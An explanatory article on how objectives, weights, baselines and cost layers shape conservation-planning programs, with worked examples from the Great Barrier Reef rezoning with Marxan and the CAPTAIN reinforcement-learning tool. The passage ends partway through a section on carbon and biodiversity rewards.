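# Specifying objectives for AI systems that make conservation and land-management decisions

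## How a planning program turns values into a choice of land

Conservation planning means deciding where to protect, restore or manage nature when there is too little money and land to do everything. Computer programs now help governments, charities and researchers choose land for reserves or replanting, forests to thin, and threatened species to fund. Some of these programs learn from data and many do not, but all need an objective, which is a written rule for judging which of two plans is better. People disagree about this rule because writing it means deciding what state of nature to aim for, how to measure it, and whose losses to count.

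The formal method behind many of these programs is systematic conservation planning. Kukkala and Moilanen (2012), in *Core concepts of spatial prioritisation in systematic conservation planning*, trace it to the early 1990s, when researchers observed that reserves had mostly been created piecemeal, in places with a special location or fine scenery. Planners using the method state their goals in numbers, check how far existing reserves meet them, and only then look for new sites. Demand for it is likely to grow. Giakoumi, Richardson and colleagues, in *Advances in systematic conservation planning to meet global biodiversity goals*, point out that 196 countries committed under the Kunming–Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework of 2022 to protecting 30% of the planet by 2030 and restoring 30% of degraded ecosystems.

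### Predicting and deciding

Much of the AI in conservation recognises or predicts things and leaves the choice of action to people. In November 2026 the University of Oxford Department of Biology's *Scientists set out roadmap for the next generation of AI* described existing tools that can identify animals in photographs, recognise wildlife sounds, and predict where species might occur. The larger "ecological foundation models" that the roadmap proposes would also make predictions, such as which flowers a little-studied pollinator visits. In *Reflections from the Workshop on AI-Assisted Decision Making for Conservation*, Xu, Rolf and colleagues (2023) classify such work as "understand the world" and separate it from "act in the world", which includes designating new conservation areas and sending out ranger patrols.

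Anyone can check a prediction against observation, at least in principle. A recommendation needs something more, a judgement about which outcomes are better. Gimenez, Keller and Milleret (2026), in *Bayesian decision theory for wildlife management under uncertainty*, show the step from one to the other with French wolves. Wolves returned to France in the 1990s, and each year the authorities set a legal quota for shooting them. A statistical model gives the range of likely wolf numbers next year under each quota. To choose among the quotas, Gimenez and colleagues add a formula for how good each one is:

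$$U(a) = (b - c)\,a - \alpha\,P(N < N_{min})$$

Here *a* is the number of wolves removed, *b* the benefit of each removal (less damage to livestock, say) and *c* its ethical, political or economic drawbacks. The last term is a penalty equal to the probability that the population *N* falls below a minimum, multiplied by α, which sets how much this risk matters. With the authors' illustrative values (*b* = 0.4, *c* = 0.15, α = 100 and a minimum of 900 wolves), each removal adds 0.25 to the total and each percentage point of risk subtracts 1. One point of risk therefore cancels the net benefit of removing four wolves. Doubling α raises that to eight wolves and produces a more cautious quota from the same census. The wolf data are real, but the weights are for teaching, and the authors did not do the analysis to set an actual quota.

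Their second case has the opposite aim. Muskrats in the Netherlands burrow into dykes, so the calculation counts every surviving animal as a loss and divides a fixed amount of trapping effort among the provinces to leave as few as possible. Both formulas use population estimates, but people set the goals of keeping wolves above 900 and muskrats as close to zero as the trapping effort allows.

The plan also depends on predictions of where species live. Giakoumi and colleagues used two models of white shark distribution in the Mediterranean, both built from the same data. For each model, they had the same program select areas to conserve 60% of the distribution, using the same costs, and the priority areas differed. When a plan looks wrong, the fault may therefore lie in the predicted distribution or in the objective, and each requires a different remedy.

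Some systems recommend actions to people, while others carry them out, as an underwater robot does when it finds and injects a starfish. Land-planning tools mostly recommend. *From biodiversity modelling to conservation action* (2026) presents a priority indicator for tropical forests as decision support and warns against reading it as a map of where action must happen. In *Beyond Expected Value* (2026), Quintero Ossa, Silvestro and colleagues likewise intend their planning program to inform human decision-makers, not to execute decisions alone. Chapman, Scoville and colleagues, in *Power and accountability in reinforcement learning applications to environmental policy* (2022), give a reason to doubt that such tools leave the decision entirely to those people. They note that a program that recommends policies needs a list of possible policies, unlike a climate projection. Whoever draws up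 that list shapes the decision before an official sees any result.

### Four plots and a budget

Suppose an agency can afford two of the following four plots, which all cost the same.

| Plot | Area | Species present |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10 ha | a, b, c, d |
| Q | 12 ha | a, b, c |
| R | 5 ha | e |
| S | 40 ha | a |

Each plot is a planning unit, one of the parcels or grid cells that a program can select. Each has a decision variable that represents whether the agency buys it. For example, $x_P$ equals 1 if the agency buys P and 0 if it does not, and $x_Q$, $x_R$ and $x_S$ work the same way. The budget is a constraint, a condition that every acceptable plan must meet: $x_P + x_Q + x_R + x_S \le 2$. The objective function is the formula that the program is set to maximize or minimize. An agency that wants as much land as possible would maximize $10x_P + 12x_Q + 5x_R + 40x_S$.

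With so few plots one can simply write out every pair.

| Purchase | Total area | Species counts added up | Distinct species |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 22 ha | 7 | 4 |
| P and R | 15 ha | 5 | 5 |
| P and S | 50 ha | 5 | 4 |
| Q and R | 17 ha | 4 | 4 |
| Q and S | 52 ha | 4 | 3 |
| R and S | 45 ha | 2 | 2 |

If the program maximizes area, it picks Q and S. If it maximizes the summed species counts, it picks P and Q. If it maximizes the number of distinct species, it picks P and R, the only pair that contains all five species. The available land and the budget are the same each time, but the first plan leaves out two species, and the last secures less than a third as much land as the first.

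Summed counts favour Q because they credit the agency a second time for species a, b and c, which P already holds. Planners avoid this by valuing a plot by what it adds to the plots already chosen, a quantity they call complementarity. If the agency starts with P, which has four species, Q and S add none and R, the smallest plot on the list, adds one. Kukkala and Moilanen trace the idea to 1983 work on Tasmanian reserves, in which the ecologist Kirkpatrick objected that the second or third area on a ranked list might merely duplicate the species of the first. Many in the field now consider complementarity its defining concept, though Moilanen had earlier disagreed. A program that compares whole sets of sites, as the table does, doesn't need to calculate what one site adds, because requiring it to cover every species at the lowest cost already rules out wasteful overlap. On either view, a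 plot's value depends on what else the agency buys.

An agency that cares about both land and species needs a weight, a number that sets how much one goal, species or group counts against another. Suppose the objective is the number of distinct species plus *w* times the number of hectares. If one more species is worth more than 35 hectares to the agency, the best purchase is still P and R. If it is worth between 2 and 35 hectares, the best purchase is P and S, which was not the best under any of the three simple objectives. If it is worth less than 2 hectares, the best purchase is Q and S again. The agency cannot determine the right weight from a field survey.

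Planners often avoid such exchange rates by setting targets for how much of each species' range or habitat a plan must protect, then looking for the cheapest plan that meets them all. If the target is to protect each species in at least one plot, that plan is again P and R. But the budget may not cover every target. Species a occupies 62 hectares across P, Q and S, and protecting half of that area requires buying S. The agency would then need P, R and S to keep all five species, but it can pay for only two plots. Someone has to lower a target or find more money, which is again a judgement about priorities.

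Hectares and species lists are also proxies, measurable things that stand in for what people care about. The agency presumably wants the five species to survive, but a species can be present in a reserve one year and gone some years later. Kukkala and Moilanen stress this difference between representation and persistence. If e is a bird that needs 50 hectares of forest, the plan that scores all five points will lose it.

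### Scoring formulas, optimizers and learning systems

The simplest tool is a fixed scoring formula, which gives each site, habitat or species a number based on its features. People then use the numbers for ranking or trading. The formula involves no learning, and anyone with a calculator can check the result. When used to choose land, it has the weakness Kirkpatrick described. A formula that scores plots one at a time by species count ranks P first and Q second.

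An optimizer searches among combinations of plots. A hundred plots allow more than 10³⁰ different purchases, so it can't check each one. Giakoumi and colleagues distinguish programs such as Marxan, which find very good plans but don't guarantee the best one, from newer exact methods, which do guarantee it for problems of a suitable mathematical form. Planners used Marxan on the Great Barrier Reef. Neither kind of program learns from data. Both solve a problem that somebody has written down, though the species maps they use may well come from machine learning.

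Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to earn a high total reward, which is a score for the results of its actions. Chapman and colleagues explain it with a fishery. At each step the program receives the state of the system (the number of fish), takes an action (a catch quota) and gets a reward (the fish landed). After many rounds in a simulated sea, it has a policy, a rule that gives a quota for any size of stock. The reward in this example is only the harvest. It does not include the effect on seabirds that eat the same fish unless the designers add it, and designers who described the stock as part of a wider ecosystem would get a different policy.

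Reinforcement learning suits decisions that come in a sequence, such as protecting land bit by bit while the climate changes. CAPTAIN, a reinforcement-learning program for choosing protected areas, originally included a penalty for cost in its reward. Quintero Ossa and colleagues took the budget out of the reward and made it a hard limit, so a large enough ecological gain can no longer justify going over budget, as it could under the penalty. Practical use lags behind the research. In 2022, Chapman and colleagues described reinforcement learning in environmental decisions as mostly a proposal, and the species outcomes that Quintero Ossa and colleagues reported in 2026 come from a simulation built on New Zealand marine data.

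### Measuring nature, and against what

A biodiversity metric is a rule that turns the variety or condition of living things into a number. Counting the distinct species in a place, for example, gives its species richness. Burgess, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *Global Metrics for Terrestrial Biodiversity*, compiled a database of 573 biodiversity-related metrics, indicators, indices and map layers, covering genes, species and ecosystems. But Fletcher (2025), in *Beyond Species Richness for Biological Conservation*, finds that species richness dominates much of conservation science. Species richness ignores how many of each species there are, so one pair of owls adds as much to a wood's score as fifty pairs.

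Some metrics describe how intact a place is. To use them, a planner must also choose a reference baseline, the state of nature against which to measure loss, damage or recovery. Burgess and colleagues give 1970, the time before humans, and the start of satellite records as examples. The choice of baseline can determine whether a program acts at all. Suppose a valley had 1,000 breeding birds before people arrived, 500 in 1970 and 400 today. The valley is 80% intact against the 1970 baseline but 40% intact against the older one. A program with a goal of 80% would leave the valley alone under the 1970 baseline and try to bring back 400 birds under the older one. Baselines can also slip as each generation, or each dataset, takes already depleted nature as normal. This problem, known as shifting baselines, arises in practice with Australia's habitat maps.

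Area is an especially influential measure in policy. Reed (2025) compared several countries' biodiversity plans with the global framework and found that they were out of line with many of its targets, but notably not the one usually read as protecting 30% of land and sea. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop measuring well once it is used as a target. A government that earns credit for hectares has a reason to buy plots like S, which are large, cheap for their size and poor in species. Its total can then rise while wildlife gains little.

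### Value choices to watch for

The first things to look for in any of the cases that follow are the baseline and the metric, and then the weights between species. These weights exist even where nobody has written them down, since a plain species count gives every species a weight of one. If the agency could afford only one plot, it would choose P under equal weights. It would choose R if species e counted for more than the other four together, which might seem right to someone who knew that e lives nowhere else on Earth.

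The time horizon is easier to overlook. A program with a ten-year horizon doesn't count a benefit that arrives in 50 years. Gimenez and colleagues also mention discounting, which gives future outcomes a different value from present ones. At a rate of 3% a year, a benefit that arrives in 50 years counts for about 23% of the same benefit today, which lowers the value of any plan that depends on trees growing.

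The cost of a plan depends on whose losses are counted. The four plots had equal prices, but the purchase price is only one kind of cost. Giakoumi and colleagues also list the expense of managing a reserve, the income people forgo when they can no longer farm or fish there, and the loss of cultural or spiritual value. If a village grazes its animals on R, the plan that saves all five species may seem inexpensive only because the formula omits the village's loss.

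Gimenez and colleagues note that different stakeholders may reach different optimal decisions from the same data, and they advise working out the objective with the people who must make the decision. Giakoumi and colleagues add that Indigenous and other communities may put language, territory or spirituality ahead of both biodiversity and income, and that some of these values are hard to map or measure. Chapman and colleagues worry that a program's developers gain influence over policy when they define the reward and the available actions. If managers follow a program's quotas and the fish stock collapses, it is unclear who is accountable.

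## The Great Barrier Reef and the goal of protecting a fifth of every habitat

Between 1999 and 2004 Australia rezoned the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park, which covers 344,400 square kilometres, about the size of Germany. The new zoning, in force since 1 July 2004, expanded the "no-take" zones, where fishing and other extraction are illegal, from 4.6% of the park to 33.3%, or from about 16,000 to about 115,000 square kilometres. The planners used Marxan, one of the optimizers described above, to generate candidate maps. A numerical objective therefore helped to shape a law, and both the planners and their critics have written about the case in detail.

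### Seventy bioregions and a minimum of 20%

The old no-take zones lay mostly on coral reefs and in remote areas, and few covered the soft seabed where trawlers work. The planners wanted to protect examples of everything in the park. Nobody knew where most of its species lived, so the planners used bioregions as a proxy. A bioregion is an area with similar physical conditions and its own characteristic plants and animals.

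Day (2020), in *Ensuring effective and transformative policy reform*, describes how the map was made. Day directed the rezoning for the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority, the agency that runs the park, and later interviewed other participants. Some of the invited experts were reluctant to draw boundaries without more data. The Authority's staff replied that otherwise they would have to draw the lines themselves, knowing far less, and the experts went ahead. The final map had 30 reef bioregions and 40 non-reef bioregions, which include seagrass meadows and the seabed between reefs.

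A committee of scientists also wrote 11 principles for choosing no-take zones, listed in the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority's *The Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Zoning Plan* (2023). Under two of them, the zones should cover at least 20% of every bioregion. Under others, zones should be at least 20 kilometres across at their narrowest and include whole reefs instead of parts. Another committee added four principles on social and economic effects and on enforcement.

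There was little evidence for 20%. In 2001 Russell Reichelt, then head of the Australian Institute of Marine Science, assessed the plan for the Authority. Reichelt considered the bioregions a sound basis but called the percentages "extremely weak in a scientific sense", and advised the Authority to defend them as expert opinion and as insurance. The scientists agreed that more protection gives more insurance. That argument favours 30% over 20%, and 40% over 30%, so it can't be used to choose a particular percentage. The committee described 20% as a minimum and expected the ideal amount to be higher.

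A flat percentage also weights bioregions implicitly. It requires the same share of a species-poor bioregion as of a rich one, and the same share of an unthreatened bioregion as of one that trawlers cross every week. The bioregions were still a fairly good proxy for habitats. Day reports a 2016 check by Bridge and colleagues of 39 habitats and communities that were unknown or poorly mapped at the time of the rezoning. The new zones protected at least 20% of each of 35 of these.

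### What Marxan minimizes

Ian Ball and Hugh Possingham had developed the program under the name Spexan, and planners had used it for Australian forests. Possingham told Day that the main thing they did for the Reef was rename it. The program became the most widely used of its kind, and the developers of the learning system CAPTAIN later used it as their benchmark.

Marxan gives every possible plan a score and looks for the lowest. The Serra-Sogas, Kockel and colleagues (2020), in *Marxan User Manual*, list the parts of the score, which in its usual form is:

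$$\text{Score}=\sum_i c_i x_i+B\sum_i\sum_h \ell_{ih}\,x_i(1-x_h)+\sum_j F_j\,p_j\,\frac{s_j}{t_j}$$

The first sum is the total cost of the plan. As before, $x_i$ is 1 if the plan includes planning unit *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and $c_i$ is the cost of that unit.

The middle part is the length of the plan's outer boundary times a multiplier, *B*. The edge between two neighbouring units, $\ell_{ih}$, counts only if one unit is inside the plan and the other is outside. Suppose the planning units are one-kilometre squares and two plans meet all the targets. One has ten scattered squares, costs 100 and has 40 kilometres of boundary. The other is a three-by-four block, costs 120 and has 14 kilometres of boundary. The scattered plan has the lower, and therefore better, total if *B* is 0 (100 against 120), but the block does if *B* is 1 (134 against 140).

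The last part penalizes missed targets. For each feature *j*, such as a species or a bioregion, $t_j$ is the target and $s_j$ is the shortfall. The program estimates $p_j$, the cost of meeting that target on its own, and the user sets the factor $F_j$. Suppose that *B* is 0 and that dropping one square from the scattered plan would save 10 but leave the seagrass target a quarter unmet. If the seagrass target would cost 20 on its own and its factor is 1, the penalty is 5, so the program drops the square and misses the target. With a factor of 3, the penalty is 15, so the program keeps the square. Marxan can therefore miss a target to reduce costs, unless the user sets that target's factor high enough. The user can also add a penalty for plans that exceed a spending limit.

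*Lab 6*, a university exercise, explains that Marxan searches by simulated annealing because it can't score every plan. It starts with a set of units, adds or removes one at random, and recalculates the score. It keeps every change that lowers the score and sometimes one that raises it, because a search that accepts only improvements can get stuck on a mediocre plan. The chance of accepting a change that raises the score by Δ is $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where *T* is a "temperature" that falls during the run. If a change adds 5 to the score, the program accepts it about 61% of the time when *T* is 10 and less than 1% when *T* is 1.

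Marxan can produce a different plan each time it runs, and most runs may miss the best one. *Split diversity in constrained conservation prioritization using integer linear programming* reports that Marxan found the best plan in 7 of 50 runs on one test problem and 3 of 50 on another. Users therefore run it many times, and many map how often each unit appears in the resulting plans.

Users must supply the targets, the costs, the multiplier and the penalty factors. They usually choose the last two by trial, producing plans under several settings and picking the one whose balance they like. The *calibrating trade offs tutorial* for prioritizr, a newer program, describes this procedure. Users also choose the cost layer, the map of what each unit costs. If cost means area, a prawn ground is no more expensive than empty water of the same size. If cost means the value of the catch, the program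 tends to avoid the prawn ground. Because the program adds all the costs together, a dollar lost by a struggling family business counts the same as a dollar lost by a large fleet.

### From candidate map to final map

Marxan could only sort the Reef into no-take zones and everything else, while the park had seven kinds of marine zone. Each run took a night, partly because the Authority had asked for a minimum reserve size. Day writes that the planners ran it many times and chose one result as the basis for the no-take network. They then adjusted that network by hand and drew the other zones by more traditional methods. Possingham complained to Day that for years the Authority had run the program without costs, because its ecologists wanted an ecologically pure starting point. Later runs included social and economic data.

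Public submissions then changed the map twice, with about 10,000 arriving before the draft plan of June 2003 and about 21,000 after it. Devillers, Pressey and colleagues, in *Reinventing residual reserves in the sea*, compared the draft with the final plan and found a 73% overlap between their no-take zones. The changes cut the impact on trawling by a further 49%. These figures leave out part of the human contribution, because the first round of submissions had already made the draft differ from Marxan's output.

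Just before the minister took the plan to Parliament, the Queensland Seafood Industry Association asked for changes in 12 areas. One of the Authority's officers told Day that the agency had conceded "seven and a half" of them before the officer advised against conceding more, because the plan was losing its ecological integrity for nothing.

Marxan supplied a starting point, and people decided where most of the lines went. Almost all the politicians Day interviewed credited the political process more than the science, and a leading scientist said the rezoning would have happened with half the data. These are insiders' recollections, but they fit the record of changes. The numerical targets still mattered during the bargaining, because staff could check each new version of the network against the principles. When they moved a zone to suit fishers, they could see whether 20% of its bioregion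 was still protected.

Many people could not understand how a goal of 20% had led to a total of 33%. Day gives several reasons. The Authority expected the 11 principles together to require about 25–30% of the park, and it had promised not to shrink existing no-take zones. Some of the 33% also comes from remote offshore bioregions, where few people objected and the Authority protected much more than the minimum.

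### The dispute with fishers

Relations between the Authority and commercial fishers were already poor after conflicts over dugongs and trawling in the 1990s. Fishers asked for evidence that the new zones would benefit fishing, and asked why size limits and seasonal closures were not enough. The Authority replied that the zones were meant to protect all the Reef's biodiversity, most of which nobody fishes for. Better maps could not have settled this dispute because the two sides disagreed about the objective.

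Better maps reduced the losses. About halfway through the process, the Authority obtained two years of satellite tracking data from trawlers, and planners then moved draft zones off popular trawling grounds. No other fishery on the Reef had trackers at the time, and most of the remaining data came from logbooks that placed catches in squares about 54 kilometres wide, so planners could avoid trawling grounds far more precisely than the places other fishers used. In a later survey that Day cites, about 56% of recreational fishers said they had lost at least one regular spot, though they had found others.

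The Authority estimated the economic impact at A$2.8 million a year, the net value of the fish production in the newly closed areas. After Parliament approved the plan, the federal government set up a compensation scheme with an initial budget of A$10 million. Ministers widened the rules several times and in 2006 removed the cap on business restructuring grants. The total reached about A$250 million, nearly 90 years of the estimated annual loss. The comparison is a little unfair because the scheme also paid processors, suppliers and workers on shore. But a review that Day quotes called the sum disproportionate, and one fisher told Day that the industry had set out "to make this thing cost absolutely as much as possible" so that no government would try again. A cost layer made of catch values doesn't include this kind of compensation cost.

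During the 2004 election campaign, the government promised to review the law behind the park. The Australian Government's *Review of the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Act 1975* (2006) drew on 227 submissions and 36 meetings, but the minister had ruled out reopening the zones. According to the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority, the review found that the rezoning had a well-considered scientific basis and had involved more than 66 major changes for commercial and recreational fishers. It attributed many complaints to disagreement with the science and a perceived lack of transparency. It recommended that any future rezoning include longer consultation and substantial social and economic data, and that the minister approve the operating principles beforehand. Under that last recommendation, an elected politician would have to accept a figure like the 20% before anyone drew new zones.

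Later surveys provided part of the evidence fishers had asked for. Across the Reef, the total weight of coral trout, the main target of the reef line fishery, was about 2.5 times higher in no-take zones than on fished reefs. Most species that people don't fish for showed little difference, as did the cover of corals and other seabed life.

### Reserves where few people wanted to fish

The rezoning reduced the area open to trawling from 51% of the park to 34%, but trawlers lost only 4.8% of the area they had worked in 2003, and 0.82% of the area they had worked more than once. Day cites these figures as good news because they mean the plan did the industry little harm. The same figures worry Devillers and colleagues, because closing areas where no one trawls does nothing to reduce the damage trawling already causes.

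Protected areas are "residual" when governments put them in places that fishing, mining and drilling companies don't want. Minimizing cost encourages this. A program whose only goal is to protect a fifth of the sea as cheaply as possible will pick the fifth that nobody uses. The total area looks impressive, but the habitats under the most pressure remain open to these industries.

Australia's national network of marine reserves, completed in 2012, added more than 2.3 million square kilometres of reserves, apparently without any numerical target for individual bioregions or habitats. Devillers and colleagues found that past catches were 5.6 to 13.9 times lower in the new reserves than in the waters left open. The median bioregion on the continental shelf, where most fishing and drilling takes place, had 2.3% of its area in no-take reserves, compared with 16.4% for bioregions beyond the shelf.

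On the Reef, the 20% minimum for each of 70 bioregions limited the problem, because the planners could not make up for a heavily trawled bioregion by protecting more of an untrawled one. But they could still choose the least trawled fifth of each bioregion, and protection was lowest in the bioregions with the most trawling, where up to 78% of the area stayed open. Whether this harmed wildlife depends on whether the untrawled parts of a bioregion contain the same species as the trawled parts, which Devillers and colleagues say nobody knows. They call the rezoning exemplary for its time but advise others not to copy the flat 20% and instead to set higher targets for habitats that are rare, varied or under threat.

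Unused water can also be worth protecting, because a reserve there costs little now and can keep industry out later, when closing the area might be much harder. Fleury, O'Hara and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritizing reducing impacts on species to minimize residual reserves*, accept this and look for a plan that also reduces existing harm. They used world maps of 773 threatened marine species and of the harm that fishing, bycatch, shipping and habitat loss do to each one. The cheapest plan that covered 30% of every species' range contained 17.3% of the total harm. They then required the plan to contain at least 17.3% of the harm to each species too. The new plan contained 21.0% of the total harm, about a fifth more, for less than 1% more area and about 7% more cost.

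Dropping the 30% range targets and keeping only the harm targets produced a plan that needed 60% less area than the original and cost 40% less. The paper considers this plan politically unrealistic because it closes the places that industry uses most. These results don't account for boats that move elsewhere when a reserve closes their grounds, so the real benefits would be smaller. Even so, the 7% needed to correct much of the bias is modest, which suggests that residual reserves result largely from what planners leave out of the targets.

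### Other ways to state the problem

The Reef's planners asked for a low-cost plan that met every target. In mathematical form, with $r_{ij}$ for the amount of feature *j* in planning unit *i*, the task is:

$$\text{minimize }\sum_i c_i x_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i r_{ij}x_i\ge t_j\ \text{ for every feature } j$$

An agency with a fixed budget may prefer to reverse this and ask for the most benefit it can afford:

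$$\text{maximize }\sum_j w_j y_j\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i c_i x_i\le \text{budget}$$

Here $y_j$ is 1 if the plan meets the target for feature *j* and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the weight of that feature. The four plots in the previous section show how the minimum-cost and maximum-benefit problems differ. P has species a, b, c and d, Q has a, b and c, R has only e, and S has only a. If the agency can afford only one plot, it cannot cover all five species, so the minimum-cost problem has no acceptable answer. Under the maximum-benefit problem with equal weights, the agency buys P and leaves e uncovered.

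Zonation, another widely used program, needs no targets. It ranks the whole landscape from most to least valuable, and an agency protects as much of the top as it can. One way to build such a ranking is to repeatedly discard the plot whose loss does the least harm, but this requires a definition of harm. Suppose harm is the share of a species' remaining plots that is lost. Any sensible rule discards S first, since it contains only species a, which also occurs in two other plots. If the program then adds up the losses of all species, discarding Q scores 1.5 (half the remaining plots of each of a, b and c) and discarding R scores 1 (the only remaining plot of e). The program therefore discards R, and P and Q rank highest. If it counts only the loss to the worst-hit species, it discards Q instead, and P and R rank highest. Even without targets, the choice of rule affects whether one species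 is sacrificed for several others.

In *Evaluating trade-offs between species targets and average coverage in spatial conservation planning*, Cavalcante, Kujala and colleagues compared minimum-cost plans with Zonation's rankings on five datasets, from Bornean butterflies to the world's land mammals. Given the same area, the rankings covered an average of 71% of a species' range and the minimum-cost plans covered 40%. The gap was small for the butterflies at a 10% target (13% against 11%) and large for the mammals at a 30% target (80% against 40%). The minimum-cost plans met every species' target, while the rankings left some species below theirs.

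Measuring average coverage favours Zonation, whose lead developer was one of the researchers. A minimum-cost program stops adding coverage once it meets a target, because its objective gives no value to exceeding it. Plans that protect species with tiny ranges also score well, since a few sites can cover nearly all of such a range. The difference is still large enough to matter to a planner whose main aim is to protect most species well. On the Reef, a guaranteed minimum had a practical advantage. Fishers pressed hardest for access to the most valuable grounds, and a ranking would have given the Authority no fixed point at which to refuse.

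### What exact solvers changed

Exact programs such as prioritizr guarantee the best plan and treat targets as true constraints, so they reject any plan that misses a target, whatever its cost. *Exact integer linear programming solvers outperform simulated annealing* (Schuster, Hanson and colleagues, 2020) tested two exact solvers against Marxan in British Columbia. The exact plans were 12–30% cheaper than Marxan's, and the best solver was on average 1,071 times faster.

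The size of the gap may depend on the test problem. In PeerJ's published *Review History* (2020), one reviewer pointed out that this problem had more than three times the 50,000 planning units usually recommended as Marxan's limit, and asked whether the results would hold for a more typical case. But the direction of the result is not in much doubt, and a saving of even 12% could pay for a lot of extra land. Exact solvers also make mistakes easier to trace, because a strange plan must come from the data or the way someone stated the problem, whereas with Marxan the search itself may have failed.

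Another reviewer compared the choice to one between a Porsche and a pick-up truck, where the Porsche is faster unless you need to build a house. The reviewer noted that running a planning program takes about a week, while the whole process of planning and negotiation can take ten years.

*Integrating Climate Change Resilience Features*, a study of Ningaloo Marine Park in Western Australia, shows how much a plan can depend on the way the problem is stated. The researchers used Marxan with a target of 34% for each feature throughout. When they counted only biodiversity features and ignored the existing zones, the program selected 28.3% of the park. When they added features linked to climate resilience and kept all the existing no-take zones, it selected 53%. A better solver might have made both plans smaller, but the choice between them depends on the park's purpose.

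## CAPTAIN, a learning system whose choices change with its reward

CAPTAIN is a reinforcement-learning program that learns to choose land step by step in a simulated world that keeps changing, whereas Marxan produces one plan from one set of maps. *Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence* (Silvestro, Goria and colleagues, 2022) introduced CAPTAIN for choosing protected areas. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Ecological Restoration for Climate and Biodiversity* (Silvestro, Goria and colleagues, 2026) extended it to choosing land to restore. In both papers, the researchers trained the program several times with different rewards, so the experiments show how much a plan depends on its objective.

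### How the program learns

The biologist Daniele Silvestro compares CAPTAIN's training to a video game in The Conversation's *We built an AI tool to help set priorities for conservation*. The player places protected areas in an artificial world, earns a reward for each species that survives, and has to play many times to get good.

The artificial world is a grid of cells that contain individuals of many species. Farming, logging or fishing adds disturbance, a number from 0 to 1 that kills more of the sensitive species than of the hardy ones. In the restoration version, the number of individuals *N* of a species in a cell changes at each step as follows:

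$$N_t=\min\big(N_{t-1}(1-S\delta)\,G+I,\;K\big)$$

Here *S* is the species' sensitivity, δ the disturbance in the cell, *G* the growth rate, *I* the number of arrivals from other cells and *K* the most individuals the cell can hold. Suppose a cell has 20 trees of one species, with *S* = 0.5, δ = 0.8, *G* = 1.5 and no arrivals. At the next step it has 18. If the program restores the cell, δ falls to 0 and the 20 trees become 30, if the cell can hold that many.

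Each step of the restoration version has four parts:

1. The program describes every cell with 16 numbers. These include its disturbance, its cost, the carbon it could regain, and how many species live there but in none of the cells restored so far. This last count lets the program take account of complementarity.
2. A small neural network, which is a formula with adjustable numbers, turns each description into a score. It has only about 60 adjustable numbers and uses the same ones for every cell. A larger network did not do significantly better.
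3. The program restores the 100 cells with the highest scores.
4. The species grow, die and spread under the new conditions, and the program calculates the reward.

After 30 steps the program has restored 3,000 cells, about 30% of the land. The 2022 version instead protected one block of 25 cells at each step until the money ran out. Protection kept disturbance in the block low but did not stop climate change there.

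During training, the program makes random changes to the numbers in its network, plays a whole game with each altered network, and shifts the numbers towards those of the networks that scored well. It does this without being shown which cells are the right ones. The restoration version went through 5,000 rounds of this training. Quintero Ossa and colleagues point out that because the method uses only the total score for a whole game, it cannot distinguish early decisions that mattered from those that did not.

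A trained program can also be unreliable in situations that seldom came up in training. Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions*, tested reinforcement learning on a fishing problem where the best policy is known to be to stop fishing when the stock is below a certain size and to catch any surplus above it. Their program earned as much as the best policy without being given the equations behind the fish population. But its quotas were a little too low, mainly for very large stocks, which were rare in training. They then gave it the records of Argentine hake from 1986 to 2014, when the stock fell sharply. The program recommended much smaller catches than the fleet took and eventually a closure, though nobody can know whether the hake would have recovered.

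### Rewards for species, money and area

In the 2022 experiments, Silvestro and colleagues trained CAPTAIN with three rewards and compared each result with random protection on the same budget. The figures are averages over 250 simulations.

| What the reward counted | Result compared with random protection |
|---|---|
| Species that survive | About 26% more species saved |
| Commercial value of surviving species, such as timber price | Species losses only 10.9% lower |
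| Area protected | 27.6% more cells protected, 13.6% more species lost |

The second policy let many species die out to save a few valuable ones. The third bought the cheapest cells, much as the agency in the four-plot example bought Q and S when it wanted hectares. Under both policies, species outcomes varied a lot between simulations and were not significantly different from those under random protection. So the experiment shows that a large gain in area brought no dependable gain in species, but it does not firmly establish that maximizing area is worse for species than choosing at random.

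The quality of the data mattered less than its age. The 26% came from perfect surveys repeated at every step. Repeated surveys that recorded only which species were present, with errors typical of volunteers, gave 24.9%. A single perfect survey at the start gave 20%.

The first reward counts survival, which avoids one of the proxy problems described earlier. In one simulation the protected blocks contained 447 species, but only 421 species survived, because the climate changed inside the blocks too. A reward for the number of species inside reserves would have counted all 447.

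### The comparison with Marxan in Madagascar

Silvestro and colleagues tested CAPTAIN with real maps, using 1,517 tree species that grow only in Madagascar. They divided the island into 22,394 planning units of 5 by 5 kilometres. The target was to protect 10% of each species' potential range. The budget covered at most 10% of the units, or fewer if the plan included expensive ones. Many trees have probably vanished from heavily disturbed units, but the researchers did not know which, so they drew 50 random versions of the data.

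CAPTAIN met the target for every species in 68% of the versions, while Marxan did so in at most 2%. CAPTAIN also protected a larger share of species' ranges, with a median of 22% compared with Marxan's 14%. CAPTAIN had trained only on invented species and had no further training on Madagascar.

The conditions did not suit Marxan especially well because it normally looks for the cheapest plan that meets the targets. The researchers had to add a penalty for exceeding the budget, and they chose its strength after some testing. They ran Marxan 100 times on each version of the data and kept the best plan, both with and without its penalty for scattered units. Marxan's poor result could still come from the settings or from its imperfect search. CAPTAIN's successes prove that a plan meeting every target within the budget existed in at least 68% of the versions. Given the same data, an exact solver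 would have found such a plan in every version where one existed. For a single decision on fixed maps, the test is therefore stronger evidence of Marxan's limits than of the need for a program that learns.

The case for using a learning system is stronger when a plan develops over time. In simulations where both programs spent the whole budget at once, CAPTAIN did better than Marxan in 64% of cases and reduced species loss by an average of 9.2%. When both added one unit per step and CAPTAIN received new survey data each time, it did better in 77.2% of cases and reduced losses by 18.5%. But CAPTAIN had trained in worlds built by the same simulator, an advantage it would not have in a real landscape.

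### Carbon, species and cost in one reward

Many restoration projects pay for themselves by selling carbon credits, which gives them a reason to plant wherever carbon is cheapest. The 2026 paper asks how much carbon a project would have to give up to help threatened species as well. Its total reward at each step is:

$$\text{reward}=w_1\times\text{carbon score}+w_2\times\text{biodiversity score}+w_3\times\text{budget score}$$

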